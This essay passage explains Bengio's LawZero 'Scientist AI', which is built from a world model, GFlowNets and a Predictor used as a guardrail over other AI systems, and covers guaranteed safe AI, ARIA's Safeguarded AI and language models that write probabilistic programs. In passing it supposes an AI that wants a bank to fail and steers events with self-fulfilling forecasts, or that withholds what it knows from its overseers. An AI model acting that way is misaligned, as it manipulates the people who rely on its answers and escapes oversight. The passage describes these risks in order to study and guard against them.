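Statisticians disagree about how much the graphs add. A reviewer on Andrew Gelman's blog, in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), strongly agrees with Pearl that qualitative questions about the direction of arrows differ from quantitative ones about the size of effects, but doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. Many researchers prefer potential outcomes, which assign each patient one outcome with the treatment and one without it, though researchers can observe only one of them. Wang, Richardson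 and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat potential outcomes, structural equations and causal graphs as three frameworks for the same subject.

Economists use causal graphs less than epidemiologists do. Pearl complained in 2018 that they had chosen algebra instead and so lacked simple ways to see which of their assumptions the data could test. Economists often rely on events that resemble experiments, such as a lottery for places at a popular school. Comparing the winners' later earnings with the losers' can show what the school contributed, if winning affects earnings only through attending the school. A causal graph represents that assumption by having no arrow directly from the lottery to earnings.

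## New attempts to build safer AI on explicit probability models

Since 2024, several projects have tried to put explicit probability models back inside AI systems, mostly to make them safer. The projects still use neural networks to propose the models or compute with them. People can question or check the explicit part, which is also what Yudkowsky wanted in 2008 when he asked for transparent designs.

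Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who won the 2018 Turing Award, launched the nonprofit LawZero on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions about the world but takes no actions in it. The nonprofit started with $30 million and over a dozen researchers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* lists the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn among its backers.

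### A network for theories and a network for answers

Bengio's team described Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The design assumes that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence but no goals, and it can act only by giving answers. It consists of two neural networks, a world model and an inference network. The world model proposes theories, which are pieces of causal models with named variables and arrows between them. The inference network answers questions by approximating the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability.

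The prior favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. People can read these theories, unlike the neural network weights that most Bayesian deep learning methods sample.

Separating the world model from the inference network is also meant to save data. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. If the world is similar, a system needs real data only to find the rules, and can then train its inference network on as many simulated examples as its computers can produce. Go is an easier case, however, because its rules are complete and certain, and nobody has comparable rules for a hospital or an economy. Bengio's team acknowledged that this approach had generally been less successful where the world model had to be learned.

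### Sampling theories with generative flow networks

The world model should propose each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. A program can score any one theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. To turn that score into a probability, it would have to divide by the sum of the scores of all theories, and computing that sum is the partition function problem again. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to sample theories in proportion to their scores without computing the sum.

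Suppose fish are dying in a pond, and the cause may be heat, a pesticide, both or bad luck. Each extra cause in an explanation halves its prior probability.

| Theory | Prior weight | Relative likelihood | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Heat | 2 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| Pesticide | 2 | 4 | 8 | 25% |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12.5% |

A GFlowNet builds a theory step by step. Here it starts with no causes, and at each step it either adds one or stops. We can picture 32 litres of water flowing through these choices, with each theory collecting as many litres as its score. Heat alone collects 16 litres. The theory with both causes collects 4 litres, half through heat and half through pesticide, so 16 + 2 = 18 litres must flow from the start to heat. The sampler should therefore add heat first with probability 18/32, and then stop with probability 16/18. Multiplying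 these gives 50%, the posterior probability of heat alone.

With billions of theories nobody can work out the flows by hand, so a neural network learns them. For each path it tries, training reduces the gap between the two sides of

Z × P(building the theory by this path) = score × P(taking it apart by the same path)

For the path that reaches "both" through heat, the left side is 32 × 18/32 × 2/18 = 2. The right side is 4 × 1/2 = 2, because someone taking the theory apart could remove either cause first. The network also learns Z, the total of 32. If the two sides match on every path, the network samples exactly from the posterior.

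Sampling theories in proportion to their probability matters for safety. Suppose someone proposes cooling the pond with water from a farm ditch that may contain the pesticide. This would help if heat is killing the fish, but would kill the rest if the pesticide is to blame. A program that keeps only its best theory would calculate no risk, while one that averages over all four theories would calculate a 37.5% chance that the plan kills the remaining fish.

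However, training can only compare the theories that the network tries. If it never tries the pesticide theory, its error can be zero on every theory it was trained on while three-eighths of the posterior is missing. Bengio's team compared the search to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and suggested including every theory that human scientists have proposed. The team also acknowledged in its 2025 paper that researchers had tested these methods only on short theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than the leading language models.

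### Claims, facts and self-fulfilling forecasts

In July 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal argument that such a system would be safe. The paper describes a "Predictor" that gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language and an "Explainer" that suggests other statements relevant to the question.

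Before training, another program rewrites the data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". Suppose half the wild mushrooms in a region are edible and half are poisonous, and a website calls 95% of the edible ones and 40% of the poisonous ones safe. A network that imitates text learns to repeat the website's claim that a mushroom is safe. The Predictor should instead treat the claim as evidence and give a probability of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.2), or about 70%, that the mushroom is edible.

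For this to work outside science and mathematics, where most of the data are claims, the Explainer must always consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of "someone claimed X". But a network might learn to use "X is true" for what well-informed people believe, which would explain most texts about equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the true facts because a single fact can explain many claims, but they say this assumption needs testing. They also specify what the rewriting program must do but don't provide one.

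The second condition is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The danger is easiest to see with self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers trust an AI's forecasts. If it announces a 10% chance that the bank will fail, they stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so an AI that wanted the bank to fail could announce 90% without being any less accurate.

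The design handles this with Pearl's do-operator. The Predictor estimates P(failure | do(announce 10%)) and P(failure | do(announce 90%)) separately. Ordinary code outside the network then chooses which forecast to publish, using rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one.

Bengio and colleagues also state mathematically the ban on rewarding a predictor for its effects. If two futures differ only by swapping equally likely chance events, such as heads for tails, training must not favour a predictor for leading to one rather than the other. In one example, published forecasts can push a number up or down. A predictor that respects the symmetry cannot steer the number to +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −10. It can still steer the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

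### The guardrail and the safety bound

LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail, which checks answers and the proposed actions of other AI systems. It withholds an answer if

log odds of harm if released − log odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people choose. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% increases the log odds by 2.3. One that raises it from 50% to 51% increases them by only 0.04. With α = 1, the guardrail blocks the first answer and releases the second, although the second adds slightly more probability of harm. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to be careful in situations that are already dangerous.

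The paper's main theorem is about the risk that training produces a Predictor whose guardrail fails:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialised networks into bands by the size of their errors. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the dangerous share overall cannot be higher. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a billion.

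How reassuring the theorem is depends on the values of C and R. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If 20 warnings must fail, and each fails independently one time in ten, all of them fail once in 10^20 cases. But if the same misconception about a chemical causes every failure, all 20 fail together one time in ten. The theorem does not cover every such shared failure, because Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data or too little computation.

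They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours the dangerous networks. This argument makes a large C surprising, but it doesn't give a value for C. Networks that have trained for months may also have little in common with random networks that happen to make equally large errors. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior given the training data, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, agents built on top of one, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states most of these limits, but also claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Safety still trades off against usefulness, since a more cautious guardrail withholds more answers.

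Bengio has become more hopeful about the technical problem. He told 80,000 Hours that making an AI honest requires only changing the training objective and how the data is processed. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components of Scientist AI at scale. Bengio is less hopeful about the industry. In a later CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said he wanted companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

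### Guaranteed safe AI

LawZero wants a predictor that people can trust. David Dalrymple and others proposed instead to prove that a particular AI system is safe, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen
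- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

Suppose an AI controls the gate of a small reservoir and adjusts it once an hour. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 3 cm an hour when the gate is closed, and never rises when it is open. The specification requires the level to stay below 100 cm. The AI always opens the gate if the level is 96 cm or more. If the level starts below 96 cm, it is below 99 cm an hour later. If it starts between 96 and 99 cm, the gate is open and the water doesn't rise. The level therefore stays below 99 cm forever, and the proof covers every sequence of weather that the model allows.

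Verification doesn't require understanding how the AI works. The controller can be a huge neural network that can behave in any way below 96 cm, as long as it reliably opens the gate above that level. Such a proof may be hard to find but is easy to check, so one AI can search for proofs and a small, trusted program can check them.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. For example, a storm that adds 6 cm in an hour can raise the level from 95 to 101 cm. The usual response is to make the model more cautious or to add probabilities. If such storms occur in at most one hour in 100,000, the chance of one during a year (8,760 hours) is at most about 9%. The verifier can report that figure, but the guarantee then depends on the storm estimate.

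*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. This is manageable for a reservoir, but the model for a chatbot that advises millions of people would have to include those people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct.

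### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple pursued the idea as director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

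In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition for teams that would develop machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that ARIA would probably have chosen no team. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. This is a small example of Sutton's bitter lesson, because specialised work lost its value as general systems improved.

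ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explained the new plan in May 2026. Ammann said in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser, had suggested a firewall, proven correct, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In autumn 2026 ARIA was still inviting proposals, due by 31 October, and expected to fund a small number of projects (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

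The change makes success more likely but less informative about world models. Premises about software, like those about the computer chip in Yudkowsky's essay on logic, are reliable enough for long proofs. Proving that a firewall works gives little evidence about whether anyone can model an economy or a hospital well enough to prove an AI safe there. Ammann's plan still has the wider ambition. The tools should handle many kinds of model, including probabilistic graphical models, and specifications such as an upper limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

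### Probability models that language models write

Builders of graphical models had to choose the variables themselves. Language models can now do some of this work. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Lionel Wong and colleagues had a language model translate English sentences into Church, the probabilistic programming language from 2008. General statements became definitions, observations became conditions and questions became queries. An inference engine then computed the answers. They demonstrated the method on everyday reasoning about subjects including sports results, family relationships, moving objects and other people's plans, mostly with worked examples instead of large benchmarks.

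Suppose the text is about arm wrestling. The program might make half of all players strong and half weak, and let a strong player beat a weak one 90% of the time. If Anna beats Ben, and Ben has beaten Carl, the chance that Anna is strong is 74%. A new sentence is then added to the text, "Ben had flu when he played Anna." The original program has no variable for illness, so a fixed model could not use this fact. A language model can add a line that makes sick players perform like weak ones. Anna's win is then weaker evidence of her strength, so the chance that she is strong falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

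Wong, Collins and colleagues tested this kind of model-building in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025). People read short stories about sporting contests, some with unexpected details like Ben's flu, and made judgements about the players. For each story, a language model wrote a probabilistic program containing only what seemed relevant. The programs' answers to the same questions were closer to people's judgements than those the language model gave directly or after reasoning step by step.

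The test measured agreement with people, who can be wrong. It also used small situations, where general-purpose inference is fast enough. If the language model leaves something important out of the program, the engine will correctly calculate an answer from an incomplete description of the situation. But the program is short, so a reader who disagrees with its assumption that flu makes everyone weak can find that line and change it.

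### Reading and running a large world model

A world model for judging the actions of a powerful AI might contain millions of statements, which could make it almost as opaque in practice as the neural network that produced it. A program of a few lines is easy to read, but someone reading one statement a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly six years to read a million.

Bengio's team replied that nobody has to read it all. A user could ask for the explanation behind one answer and then for more detail about any part of it. Ammann similarly expects people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Both approaches would reduce the reading, but people would depend on software to find the parts that matter.

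The parts they do read may also mislead them. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that the words in a logical database meant something only to its human readers. A neural network that gives a probability for "this is safe" could likewise use the phrase differently from the people who ask. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims only that an honest system's confident answers would be trustworthy, though the system might withhold what it knows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still hold beliefs it cannot put into words. The 2025 paper had also conceded that the inference network's quick answers, which are often more precise than its explanations, would generally remain uninterpretable.

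The remaining objection is that nobody has shown that inference works at this scale. In theory, the answers approach the exact posterior with enough computation, but approximating probabilities is hard in the worst case, and the computation needed may be more than anyone can supply. Bengio and colleagues answer that the guardrail can use a stricter threshold to allow for errors in its estimates, and give no answer when it is too uncertain. But if it is uncertain about most of what an advanced AI proposes, it will block most of the useful actions too.

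Evidence that explicit models can be learned comes mostly from small environments. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose agents that learn causal Bayesian networks, including models of what other people want. They cite AXIOM, a program that mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps and needed much less data and computation than deep reinforcement learning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early results on learning models whose errors can be measured. A verifier would need such models. A guardrail would have to judge plans in a world without the simple objects and fixed rules of an arcade game.

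Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors, so the full system would need training on the scale of the leading models. His plan was to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the full system. His team proposed adapting existing language models to serve as guardrails until then, although these models learned by imitating people, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.
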